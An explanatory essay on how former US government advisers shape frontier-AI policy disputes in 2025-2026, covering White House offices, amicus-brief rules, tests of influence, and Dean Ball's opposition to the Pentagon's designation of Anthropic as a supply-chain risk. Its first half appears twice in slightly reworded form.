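# How former government advisers influence disputes over frontier AI

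## Who former advisers are and how they can act

Former government advisers are people who have left a public post, civilian or military, in which they advised on or shaped policy. In the United States, many publicly take sides in disputes over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and over the frontier developers that train these models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In 2025 and 2026, they argued in essays, hearings and court filings over the Pentagon's attempt to shut Anthropic out of military work, the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and federal efforts to override state AI laws. Some also went to work for AI companies.

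A few former advisers are internal critics who served an administration, or belong to its political camp, but oppose it on a particular policy. Dean Ball, the primary staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI strategy, is one. Others served under President Biden and disagree with the current government on many issues besides AI.

### The offices that shape AI strategy

Authority over AI is scattered across the executive branch, so anyone who wants to change a decision must first know which office will make it. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), a small White House office, drafts strategy and coordinates research agencies but cannot order companies to do anything. The National Security Council is the president's forum for foreign and military policy, and its staff work out positions that several departments can accept. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration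 calls the Department of War, gets its power mostly from being a customer. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The Commerce Department licenses chip exports and runs the government's voluntary reviews of new models. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported that by October 2026 those reviews had covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

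Above these offices there is usually a White House lead on AI, whom the press calls the AI czar. No statute creates the post, and its holder has about as much power as the president chooses to give. Under Biden, deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed chaired a White House AI council and Ben Buchanan served as special adviser on AI. Trump gave the job to David Sacks, a venture capitalist. Sacks worked from OSTP as a special government employee, a temporary status limited to 130 days of service, which he spread over more than a year (Mitchell, 2026, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*). He stepped down in March 2026 and became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of industry and academic experts. According to Reuters, he reasoned that he could make recommendations there on a wider range of technology than AI.

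Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then coordinated AI policy in practice for about eight months. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser who had helped shape the administration's strategy, was due to leave at the end of June to start an outside institution for AI policy (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*). By September, officials and executives inside and outside the government were competing to become AI czar (Curi, 2026, *Trump wants an "AI Force" to fight "doomers"*).

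On 4 October Trump gave it to Jay Clayton, who had then been director of national intelligence for two months. ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026) lists his earlier public posts as federal prosecutor in New York and chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. He leads a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", whose other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group was to report to Trump and Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

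A month later Wiles was out of that chain. Trump announced on 6 November that she would move to a different role (Phillips, 2026, *Susie Wiles, first female White House chief of staff, to leave role*), and Stephen Miller replaced her (Barmann, 2026, *Susie Wiles, First-Ever Female Chief of Staff at the White House*). The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* describes Wiles as the person who had coordinated the departments' work on AI. As of late 2026, Clayton holds the lead but no longer has the official who did most of the coordinating.

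The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to work, until about mid-February 2027. After its first official meeting, it agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science council (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The report is to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of models. Sacks left his White House post to co-chair that council, so the line between a former adviser and a serving one can be blurry.

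### National strategy from 2023 to 2026

Biden made frontier AI policy mainly through Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. It used the Korean War-era Defense Production Act to make developers report to the Commerce Department on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including the results of safety tests. In a national security memorandum of October 2024, Biden directed the military and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier models faster, and made the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute the companies' main contact for voluntary testing before release. A companion framework barred certain uses of AI, such as removing humans from decisions to use nuclear weapons.

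Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and signed a replacement three days later. According to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, the new order required the president's science adviser, his AI and crypto adviser and his national security adviser to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. They also had to work with other senior officials to write an action plan for American AI dominance.

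That plan, America's AI Action Plan, came out in July 2025. The government's summary, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, lists three pillars: accelerating innovation, building AI infrastructure, and leading international diplomacy and security. The plan recommends removing rules that slow developers, speeding up permits for data centres, and selling American AI systems to allies. It also has the Commerce Department evaluate frontier models for national security risks, so testing continued after the change of government, although the reporting duty ended.

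Because of the turnover, Biden's former advisers mostly argue for policies the present government has repealed. A former adviser who helped write the Action Plan can instead hold the administration to its own text, an argument that is much more awkward for officials to dismiss.

During 2026 the administration moved back towards some oversight. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to advanced models before release, according to *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (Washington Technology, 2026). *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (Sanger, Volz and colleagues, 2026) reported that in August officials told the largest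 developers that the government would review new models for their ability to help make biological weapons or break into classified systems. A voluntary accord followed around the end of September, under which the companies would largely police themselves.

The administration was divided throughout. According to Curi, Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were among those who had quietly encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and Michael were wary of anything that might slow development or reduce competition. Kupor suggested that the task force might divide AI regulation among several agencies. With the administration split, an outside adviser could usually find someone inside who already agreed.

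### What leaving office changes

Advisers lose their authority when they leave government. They no longer draft memos or sit in the meetings where officials decide on them. They usually lose access to classified information too, and with AI that loss soon matters because so many of the relevant facts are new. Current and former officials told Sanger and colleagues that in the summer of 2026 the government was testing how well Anthropic's Mythos model could break into highly protected foreign networks. Even a senior adviser who had left a year earlier would have had no first-hand knowledge of those tests.

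Knowledge of procedure lasts longer. Former advisers know which office writes the first draft, what findings a department must record before it acts, and which steps it tends to skip when rushed. Academics and journalists can learn this too, but slowly and mostly from outside government.

Former advisers also have contacts, though these become less useful as people leave their jobs. Sacks, Krishnan and Wiles, for example, all left or prepared to leave their White House jobs between March and November 2026.

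Reputation is harder to define. A retired general who doubts the military need for a measure will get a hearing that a law professor might not. People who criticize their own side gain further credibility because they lose friends and perhaps future appointments, which readers take as a sign of sincerity. It isn't proof, since a former adviser may also have clients, investments or a job offer that would benefit from the argument. Some of the routes open to former advisers reveal much more about these interests than others.

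### Five routes

Former advisers can act most easily through commentary. They write essays and newsletters, go on podcasts and talk to reporters. Jen Easterly, who ran the federal cybersecurity agency under Biden, told Sanger and colleagues that AI could amplify dangers her generation of officials had worried about for years. In the same article, an unnamed senior official who had recently left government argued that cutting off the National Security Agency's use of Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament". Nobody has to read or answer commentary, and commentators have no general duty to disclose who pays them.

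A former adviser normally needs a committee's invitation to testify before Congress. The testimony goes on the public record, and the witness takes questions from members who may be hostile. House rules require private witnesses to disclose certain federal grants and payments from foreign governments. Because testimony is addressed to legislators, it bears most directly on bills and oversight of agencies, and much less on an agency's immediate decisions.

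Former officials can combine their reputations by signing an open letter. Forty of them from both parties can make a position look respectable in a way that one cannot, but the text has to be bland enough for all of them to sign. Because signing takes only a minute, readers often can't tell which signatories know the subject and which signed as a favour to a friend.

An amicus brief is a written argument to a court by someone, called an amicus (plural amici), who is not a party to the case. It is meant to persuade a judge, who normally has to give reasons for a ruling, so briefs are unusually useful for tracing influence.

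Employment is the route that leaves the least public record. A former adviser can join a frontier developer, a think tank or a lobbying firm, though federal law limits contacts with former colleagues. In one small example, BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), which explained the June 2026 order to the lobbying firm's clients, includes commentary from a managing director who had been counsel to Vice President JD Vance. A former adviser inside a company also regains a kind of authority, since someone there decides what the company will offer the government and what it will refuse, but outsiders seldom learn who argued for what.

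People combine these routes, sometimes within a single week, and an essay may well turn up later as a paragraph in a brief.

### How an amicus brief reaches a court

Most federal lawsuits begin in a district court, before a single trial judge. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases there, contain no general rule on amicus briefs. The judge decides whether to accept one, subject to any local rules. Judges tend to ask whether the brief is timely and whether it adds something the parties' lawyers left out. A judge may also accept a brief and never mention it.

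Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 29, published by LII as *Rule 29. Brief of an Amicus Curiae*, governs amicus briefs in federal appeals courts. The federal government, its officers and agencies, and the states may file without permission. Everyone else needs either the consent of all parties or the court's leave, and the court may strike a brief that would force a judge off the case. Leaving office therefore brings a small formal disadvantage, because a former official needs the same consent or leave as any other private person.

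Outsiders can usually file an amicus brief easily, because parties typically consent as a matter of course, according to press coverage quoted by a California appeals blog in *some frap 29 amendments move forward* (2025). Rule-makers dropped a proposal to make private amici always ask the court for permission after a consultation that drew more than 400 comment letters, with opposition from both plaintiffs' and defendants' lawyers. They do want outsiders to file amicus briefs rather than join the lawsuit. A working draft of a separate rule, included in Eid's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules* (2026), would make the amicus brief the "preferred method for a nonparty to be heard".

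Rule 29 also has a disclosure requirement. A private amicus must state who it is and what interest it has in the case. The brief must then reveal

- whether a party's lawyer wrote any of it;
- whether a party or its lawyer gave money to fund it;
- whether anyone else did, apart from the amicus, its members and its own lawyers, and if so who.

Justia's *Rule 29* gives the full wording of the three required disclosures, which cover only the brief itself. An amicus must tell the court if an AI company paid for the drafting, but not if the company pays the former official a consulting fee for something unrelated. Whether the court learns of that fee depends on how candidly the amicus describes its interest.

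A proposed reform would require a fuller account of the amicus's identity, history, experience and interest, including whether a party owns or controls the organisation that files. It would also exempt outside contributions of $100 or less from disclosure. The Judicial Conference, the policy-making body of the federal courts, approved a version in September 2025, but the rules committees withdrew it in March 2026 because of a clause that would have exposed recent members of an organisation who helped pay for its brief. The Conference's Executive Committee thought the clause might discourage them from contributing. The advisory committee voted 5 to 1 to cut it, as Eid recounts, and the revised package went to the Judicial Conference (2026) for its September session. The package would still need the Supreme Court's approval and a waiting period in Congress, so it cannot take effect before December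 2027, and the existing disclosure rules govern every appeal brief filed in 2026.

### Telling influence from coincidence

Former advisers often want something that later happens. Three tests help to sort out whether they had anything to do with it.

The citation test is whether the decision-maker cited the adviser or recognisably repeated the adviser's argument. This is the most direct evidence of influence available, but it can overstate or understate that influence. A judge may cite a brief to support a conclusion already reached, and officials rarely give public credit to a critic who changed their minds.

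The match test is whether the decision came after the advice and matched its content. An unusual, specific recommendation that appears in the final text is much stronger evidence of influence than a popular one. Timing alone is weak evidence when policy swings as it did in 2026, when the administration cut off foreigners' access to Mythos, for example, and soon restored it. An adviser who repeats the same advice through such swings will eventually see a decision that matches it.

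A claim of influence fails the rival-cause test if something else would explain the decision equally well, such as the parties' own lawyers, company lobbying, a faction inside the government, or cost. I expect most claims to fail this test.

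## Who former advisers are and how they can act

Former government advisers are people who advised on or shaped policy in a civilian or military government post they have since left. In the United States, many of them publicly take sides in disputes over frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) and over the frontier developers that train these models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In 2025 and 2026 they argued in essays, hearings and court filings over the Pentagon's attempt to shut Anthropic out of military work, the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and federal efforts to override state AI laws. Some also went to work for AI companies.

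A few former advisers are internal critics, who served in the current administration or belong to its political camp but oppose it on a particular policy. One is Dean Ball, who was the primary staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI strategy, according to Ball's *Biography*. Other former advisers served under President Biden and disagree with the current government about much more than AI.

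### The offices that shape AI strategy

Authority over AI is spread across the executive branch, so anyone who wants to change a decision first has to know which office will make it. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), a small White House office, drafts strategy and coordinates research agencies, but it cannot give companies orders. The National Security Council is the president's forum for foreign and military policy, and its staff work out positions that several departments can accept. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has power mostly because it is a customer. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The Commerce Department licenses chip exports and runs the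 government's voluntary reviews of new models. Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026) reported that by October 2026 those reviews had covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

The White House usually has a lead on AI above these offices, whom the press calls the AI czar. No statute creates the post, and its holder has about as much power as the president chooses to give. Under Biden, the deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed chaired a White House AI council and Ben Buchanan served as special adviser on AI. Trump gave the job to David Sacks, a venture capitalist. Sacks worked from OSTP as a special government employee, a temporary status limited to 130 days of service, which he did not serve consecutively (Mitchell, 2026, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*). He stepped down in March 2026 and became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology,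 a panel of industry and academic experts. According to Reuters, he reasoned that he could make recommendations there on a wider range of technology than AI.

Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then coordinated AI policy in practice for about eight months. *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Krishnan, a White House AI adviser who had helped shape the administration's strategy, was due to leave at the end of June to start an outside institution for AI policy. By September, officials and executives inside and outside the government were competing for the czar's post, according to *Trump wants an "AI Force" to fight "doomers"* (Curi, 2026).

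On 4 October Trump gave it to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton had held that post for two months, and ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026) lists his earlier public posts as federal prosecutor in New York and chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. He leads a task force called "Super Intelligence Force". Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group was to report to Trump and Wiles.

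A month later Wiles left that chain. Trump announced on 6 November that she would move to a different role (Phillips, 2026, *Susie Wiles, first female White House chief of staff, to leave role*), and Stephen Miller replaced her (Barmann, 2026, *Susie Wiles, First-Ever Female Chief of Staff at the White House*). The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* describes Wiles as having orchestrated the departments' work on AI. In late 2026 Clayton therefore holds the lead without the official who had done most of the coordinating.

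The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about the middle of February 2027, to do its work. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that, after its first official meeting, the task force agreed to commission a report from the president's science council on AI risk, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of models. Sacks had gone to co-chair that same council, which shows that it can be hard to separate former advisers from serving ones.

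### National strategy from 2023 to 2026

Biden's main instrument was Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require developers to report to the Commerce Department on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The reports had to include safety test results. In a national security memorandum of October 2024, Biden directed the military and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier models faster and made the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute the companies' main contact for voluntary testing before release. A companion framework barred certain uses, such as removing humans from decisions to use nuclear weapons.

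Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and signed a replacement three days later. The new order, whose terms appear in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, required the president's science adviser, his AI and crypto adviser and his national security adviser to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order. It also required them to write an action plan for American AI dominance with other senior officials.

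That plan, America's AI Action Plan, came out in July 2025. The government's summary, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, lists its three pillars as accelerating innovation, building AI infrastructure, and leading international diplomacy and security. The plan recommends removing rules that slow developers, speeding up permits for data centres, and selling American AI systems to allies. It also has the Commerce Department evaluate frontier models for national security risks, so the testing work continued after the change of government, although the reporting duty ended.

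Former Biden advisers often argue for policies that the current administration has repealed. Someone who helped write the Action Plan can instead argue that the administration should follow its own text, which is much harder for officials to dismiss.

During 2026 the administration drifted back towards some oversight. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to advanced models before release, according to *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (Washington Technology, 2026). *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (Sanger, Volz and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August officials told the largest developers that the government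 would review new models for their ability to help make biological weapons or break into classified systems. Around the end of September Trump announced a voluntary accord under which the companies would, in effect, police themselves.

The administration was divided throughout this period, so an outside adviser could often find an official who already agreed. According to Curi, Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were among those who had quietly encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and Michael were wary of anything that might slow development or reduce competition. Kupor suggested that the task force might divide AI regulation among several agencies.

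### What leaving office changes

Former advisers lose their official authority on their last day. They no longer draft memos or sit in the meetings where officials decide what to do with them. They usually lose access to classified information too, which soon matters in AI because so many of the relevant facts are new. In the summer of 2026, the government was testing how well Anthropic's Mythos model could break into highly protected foreign networks, Sanger and colleagues reported, citing current and former officials. An adviser who had left a year earlier would have had no first-hand knowledge of those tests, however senior their old job.

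Knowledge of procedure lasts longer. Former advisers know which office writes the first draft, which findings a department must record before it acts, and which steps it tends to skip when rushed. Academics and journalists can learn this too, but slowly and mostly from the outside.

Former advisers also have contacts, though these become less useful as the contacts leave their jobs. Sacks, Krishnan and Wiles all left their White House jobs in 2026, and a good relationship with any of their offices was worth less by the end of the year.

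Former advisers' reputations also affect whether they are heard. A retired general who doubts the military need for a measure will get a hearing that a law professor might not. Advisers who criticize their own side gain further credibility because they lose friends and perhaps future appointments by doing so, and readers take that sacrifice as a sign of sincerity, though it isn't proof. A former adviser may also have clients, investments or a job offer that would benefit from the argument, and these interests are much more visible in some of the routes open to former advisers than in others.

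### Five routes

Commentary is the easiest way for former advisers to act. They write essays and newsletters, go on podcasts and talk to reporters. Jen Easterly, who ran the federal cybersecurity agency under Biden, told Sanger and colleagues that AI could amplify dangers that had worried officials before AI made daily headlines. In the same article, an unnamed senior official who had recently left government argued that shutting down the use of Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament". Nobody has to read or answer commentary, and commentators have no general duty to disclose who pays them.

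Former advisers normally need a committee's invitation to testify before Congress. Their testimony goes on the public record, and they face questions from members who may be hostile. House rules require private witnesses to disclose certain federal grants and payments from foreign governments. Because the audience is the legislature, testimony bears most directly on bills and oversight of agencies, and much less on an agency's immediate decisions.

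An open letter signed by forty former officials from both parties can make a position look more respectable than a single former official could, but the text has to be bland enough for all forty to sign. Signing also takes little effort, so readers often cannot tell which signatories know the subject and which signed as a favour to a friend.

An amicus brief is a written argument submitted to a court by someone who is not a party to the case, known as an amicus (plural amici). The judge it aims to persuade normally gives written reasons for an important ruling, which makes briefs unusually useful for tracing influence.

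Employment is the least publicly documented route. A former adviser can join a frontier developer, a think tank or a lobbying firm, though federal law limits contacts with former colleagues. For example, the commentary in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR's analysis of the June 2026 order, came from a managing director who had been counsel to Vice President JD Vance. Inside a company, a former adviser can also regain a kind of authority by helping to decide what the company will offer the government and what it will refuse, though outsiders seldom learn who argued for what.

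People combine these routes, and an essay may well turn up later as a paragraph in a brief.

### How an amicus brief reaches a court

Most federal lawsuits begin in a district court, before a single trial judge. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases there, contain no general rule on amicus briefs, so the judge decides whether to accept one, subject to any local rules. Judges tend to consider whether the brief is timely and whether it adds something the parties' lawyers have left out. A judge may accept a brief and never mention it.

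Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 29 governs amicus briefs in the federal appeals courts (LII, *Rule 29. Brief of an Amicus Curiae*). The federal government, its officers and agencies, and the states may file without permission. Everyone else needs the consent of all parties or the court's leave, and the court may strike a brief that would force a judge off the case. Former officials are therefore at a small formal disadvantage to current ones, because they need the same permission as any other private person.

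Parties typically consent to amicus briefs as a matter of course, according to press coverage that a blog on California appeals quotes in *some frap 29 amendments move forward* (2025). A proposal to make private amici always seek the court's permission drew more than 400 comment letters, with opposition from both plaintiffs' and defendants' lawyers, and the rule-makers backed away from it. They do want outsiders to file amicus briefs rather than join the lawsuit. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules* (Eid, 2026) sets out a working draft of a separate rule, under which the amicus brief would be the "preferred method for a nonparty to be heard".

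Rule 29 also has a disclosure requirement. A private amicus must state who it is and what interest it has in the case. The brief must then reveal

- whether a party's lawyer wrote any of it;
- whether a party or its lawyer gave money to fund it;
- whether anyone else did, apart from the amicus, its members and its own lawyers, and if so who.

Justia's *Rule 29* gives the full wording. The three disclosures concern only the brief. If an AI company paid for the drafting, the amicus should tell the court. If the company pays the former official a consulting fee for unrelated work, none of the disclosures covers it, and whether the court learns of it depends on how candidly the amicus describes its interest.

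A proposed reform would require a fuller account of the amicus's identity, history, experience and interest, and would reveal whether a party owns or controls the organisation that files. It would also exempt outside contributions of $100 or less from disclosure. The Judicial Conference, the policy-making body of the federal courts, approved a version in September 2025, but the rules committees withdrew it in March 2026, mainly because of a clause that would have identified recent members of an organisation who helped pay for its brief. That might have discouraged them from contributing. The advisory committee voted 5 to 1, with one abstention, to cut the clause, as Eid recounts, and the revised package went to the Judicial Conference (2026) for its September session. It would still need the Supreme Court's approval and a waiting period in Congress, so it cannot take effect before December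 2027, and the older disclosure rules govern the appeal briefs of 2026.

### Telling influence from coincidence

Former advisers often want something that later happens. Three tests help to sort out whether they had anything to do with it.

The citation test is whether the decision-maker cited the adviser or repeated the adviser's argument in recognisable form. This is the most direct evidence available, but it can overstate influence, because a judge may cite a brief to support a conclusion already reached. It can also understate influence, because officials rarely give public credit to a critic who changed their minds.

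The match test is whether the decision came after the advice and matched its content. An unusual, specific recommendation that appears in the final text is much stronger evidence of influence than a popular one. Timing alone is weak evidence when policy reverses quickly, as it did in 2026, when the administration cut off foreigners' access to Mythos and soon restored it. An adviser who keeps giving the same advice through such reversals will eventually see a decision that matches it.

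The rival-cause test is whether the parties' own lawyers, company lobbying, a faction inside the government, or cost would explain the decision equally well. Claims of influence are usually weakest on this test, because former advisers are rarely the only people making their argument.

The June 2026 executive order on AI is a reasonable test case for the influence of former advisers. Trump was set to sign a draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks, who had already left his post as AI czar, raised concerns, according to BGR. The White House had already invited top AI executives, Lennett (2026) noted in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Trump signed an order twelve days later.

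The citation evidence is thin because the link to Sacks rests on the word "reportedly". The timing fits very well, but the evidence from the order's content is less clear. BGR calls the June order a scaled-back version of the May draft, while Lennett calls the two nearly identical. Earlier drafts gave the government 90 days of access and the final order gives 30, but that difference doesn't show when the number changed or at whose request. Others may also have been responsible, since Michael and others still in government shared Sacks's wariness. There is a reasonable case that Sacks delayed the order, but a much weaker one that he rewrote it. He also still co-chaired a presidential council at the time, which gave him far better access than most former advisers get.

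## A former White House adviser's campaign against the Pentagon's action

Dean Ball had far less access than Sacks when he challenged the administration in February 2026. He had left the White House the previous August and held no government post, so he made his case through posts on X, a long essay and a series of interviews, including one with Ezra Klein of the New York Times. He objected to the Pentagon's decision to treat Anthropic as a danger to national security while the military was still using Anthropic's models in operations.

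### The contract and its two restrictions

In the summer of 2024, under Biden, the Defense Department agreed to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, on classified systems. The work included intelligence analysis and, potentially, recommending targets for humans to review. Ball recounted this history in a 12 March 2026 interview with the economist Russ Roberts on the podcast EconTalk (transcript, Hoover Institution 2026). In July 2025, the Trump administration expanded the contract to as much as $200 million and kept its usage restrictions, which forbid certain uses of the model.

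Two of those restrictions later led to the dispute. The military could not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to run fully autonomous weapons, which find and kill a target with no human involved. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), defended both restrictions. He had no objection in principle to autonomous weapons and thought they might prove vital, but he considered current models too unreliable to run them. He called domestic mass surveillance incompatible with democratic values, however well the model worked.

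The surveillance restriction is harder to settle because much of what worries Anthropic is legal. Apps such as weather apps collect and sell people's locations, and the government can buy this data without a warrant. Ball told Roberts that national security law often doesn't count this as surveillance. In practice, most people were safe because an analyst would need hours to piece together one person's records. A model that can do the analyst's work removes that limit. A promise to obey the law would therefore still allow much of what Anthropic wanted to prevent, and Ball agreed with the company that the law was out of date.

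### From renegotiation to designation

Ball traces the Pentagon's change of mind to Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, who reviewed the contracts in the autumn of 2025 and decided that the department could not accept the restrictions. In January 2026, a new Pentagon AI strategy required "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services within 180 days, Defense One (2026) reported. That month, the Pentagon also asked Anthropic to drop its usage policy and make Claude available for all lawful purposes, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*. Ball says Anthropic gave up many of its restrictions but kept those two.

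The Pentagon then threatened to cancel the contract. It also threatened either to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to remove the restrictions or to designate the company a supply-chain risk. This designation is a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it lets an agency exclude the supplier's products. Amodei called the last two threats contradictory, since one implied that Claude was essential and the other that Anthropic was a hazard. They are less contradictory than he suggests, because a military that depends on a supplier it distrusts has a problem, but the government could hardly have carried out both.

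On 26 February, a day before the Pentagon's deadline, Amodei said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" (Fortune, *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands*, 2026). The Pentagon had sent new contract language overnight. An Anthropic spokesperson said it contained legalese that would let the military ignore the safeguards at will (Fortune, *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex*, 2026). Late that evening, Michael wrote on X that Amodei had a "God-complex" and wanted to control the US military personally (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

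Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth acted the next day, 27 February. Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months to phase them out, and called the company "radical left" and "woke", according to Firstpost's *'Unprecedented'* (2026). Hegseth announced the designation in a post on X, reproduced in full in Peacock's *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk* (2026). He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, effective immediately. That night the Pentagon reached a deal with OpenAI for classified work.

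*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, dates the government's actions to 27 February and 3 March. Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March, several days after the announcements. The two sides had resumed talks by then. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk* that the leak of an angry internal memo, which Amodei had written on the night of the announcements, disrupted the negotiations. Amodei apologised for the memo on 5 March and said the company would go to court.

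### The Pentagon's reasons

Hegseth's post is mostly abuse, but it also argues that the military must have full access to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose. He wrote that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and that such decisions belong to an elected president, not to technology executives. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the judge later described the department's position more calmly, writing that the department believes it, and not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do.

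The Pentagon could object to the limits without wanting either of the forbidden uses. Fortune reported that the department had publicly denied that it intended to conduct mass surveillance or take humans out of targeting decisions, though the two sides may have meant different things by "surveillance" and "autonomous". The department said it was objecting to the principle of a supplier setting the limits.

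Officials also alleged that Anthropic had threatened to withdraw Claude during active operations if the company disliked what the military was doing. They feared that a contractor might build Claude into another system, binding the military to Anthropic's terms without its having signed them. In court, the department's lawyers added that Anthropic could in theory update Claude in a way that endangered national security, according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026).

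The worry about contractors seems to me the best of these arguments. An AI company can keep changing its model while the customer uses it, whereas a missile maker has little say over a missile once the army owns it. The claim that Anthropic threatened to withdraw Claude is much less convincing. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and he offered to keep supplying the military throughout a changeover. Ball told Roberts that the allegation didn't sound true and that he wanted to see whether government lawyers would repeat it under oath.

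The OpenAI deal also makes the Pentagon's principle harder to defend. As Ball described it, OpenAI did not put the same restrictions in its contract and planned to rely on technical safeguards, so its system might refuse a request that amounted to domestic mass surveillance. A private company would still be limiting what the military could do, but through the system's design instead of a clause that both sides had read.

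### Ball's argument

Ball had been senior policy adviser for AI and emerging technology at OSTP. He also advised the National Science Foundation and co-chaired several interagency AI groups, according to his website biography. Before that he spent most of a decade at conservative and free-market institutions, including the Manhattan Institute and the Calvin Coolidge Presidential Foundation. In early 2026 he was a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, and he later moved to OpenAI.

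In an early comment, Ball told the Inquirer that the Pentagon should solve its problem by cancelling the contract, and that "going on a jihad" against Anthropic was another level of escalation. After Hegseth's announcement, he posted that Nvidia, Amazon and Google would have to sell their stakes in Anthropic if Hegseth got his way. He called this "attempted corporate murder", a phrase the judge in Anthropic's lawsuit later used.

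Ball makes his full argument in *Clawed*, an essay he published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, on 2 March. It opens with his father's death, which he compares to a decades-long decline of the American republic under both parties. He told Roberts that he wrote the essay in about two hours and spent longer deciding whether to publish it. Republics survive partly because people believe in them, and he worried about starting something like a bank run.

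The rest of the essay is more lawyerly. Ball begins with ordinary defence contracts, which contain many limits on use. Telecommunications companies such as Starlink restrict where the military can use their equipment, by country. The maker of a fighter jet may certify it only for certain conditions, and flying it outside them breaches the warranty. Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons somewhat resembles the jet warranty, because the company objects that its models aren't good enough yet.

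He then concedes much to the Pentagon. Anthropic's terms feel to him more like a policy on how the customer may use the product than a warning about what it can do. He writes that the military probably should not accept such terms and that private companies probably should not try to set them. He also thinks the administration was probably right to see Anthropic as a political enemy, and he understands why it would not want to rely on a company it distrusted.

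But two administrations had accepted the terms and no law forbade them, so at worst the contract was unwise. Ball thinks the Pentagon, like any customer that regrets a contract, could reasonably have cancelled it and publicly explained why. It could also have advised its contractors against accepting similar terms from their own suppliers, or written a new procurement rule barring such terms from classified AI work. He thinks these steps would have met every concern officials had raised.

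Ball thinks the government crossed a line when it threatened Anthropic's other business. In his view, the state can decline to buy from a company, but it can't set out to destroy the company for refusing its terms. He asks readers to imagine the military offering to buy the world's Google search data and threatening Google with a designation if it said no. Google would be paid, but it could no longer refuse, and Ball thinks private property means very little without the right to refuse.

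Ball also expected the designation to damage American AI in general. American companies with government business already avoided the Chinese developer DeepSeek because Washington might one day act against it. After 27 February, they had to worry that Washington might do the same to any American supplier. Investors would want a higher return for that risk, so companies would build fewer data centres. Foreign governments would have another reason to develop their own models, and Ball thought the American AI Exports Program, which he had worked on in government, was probably doomed.

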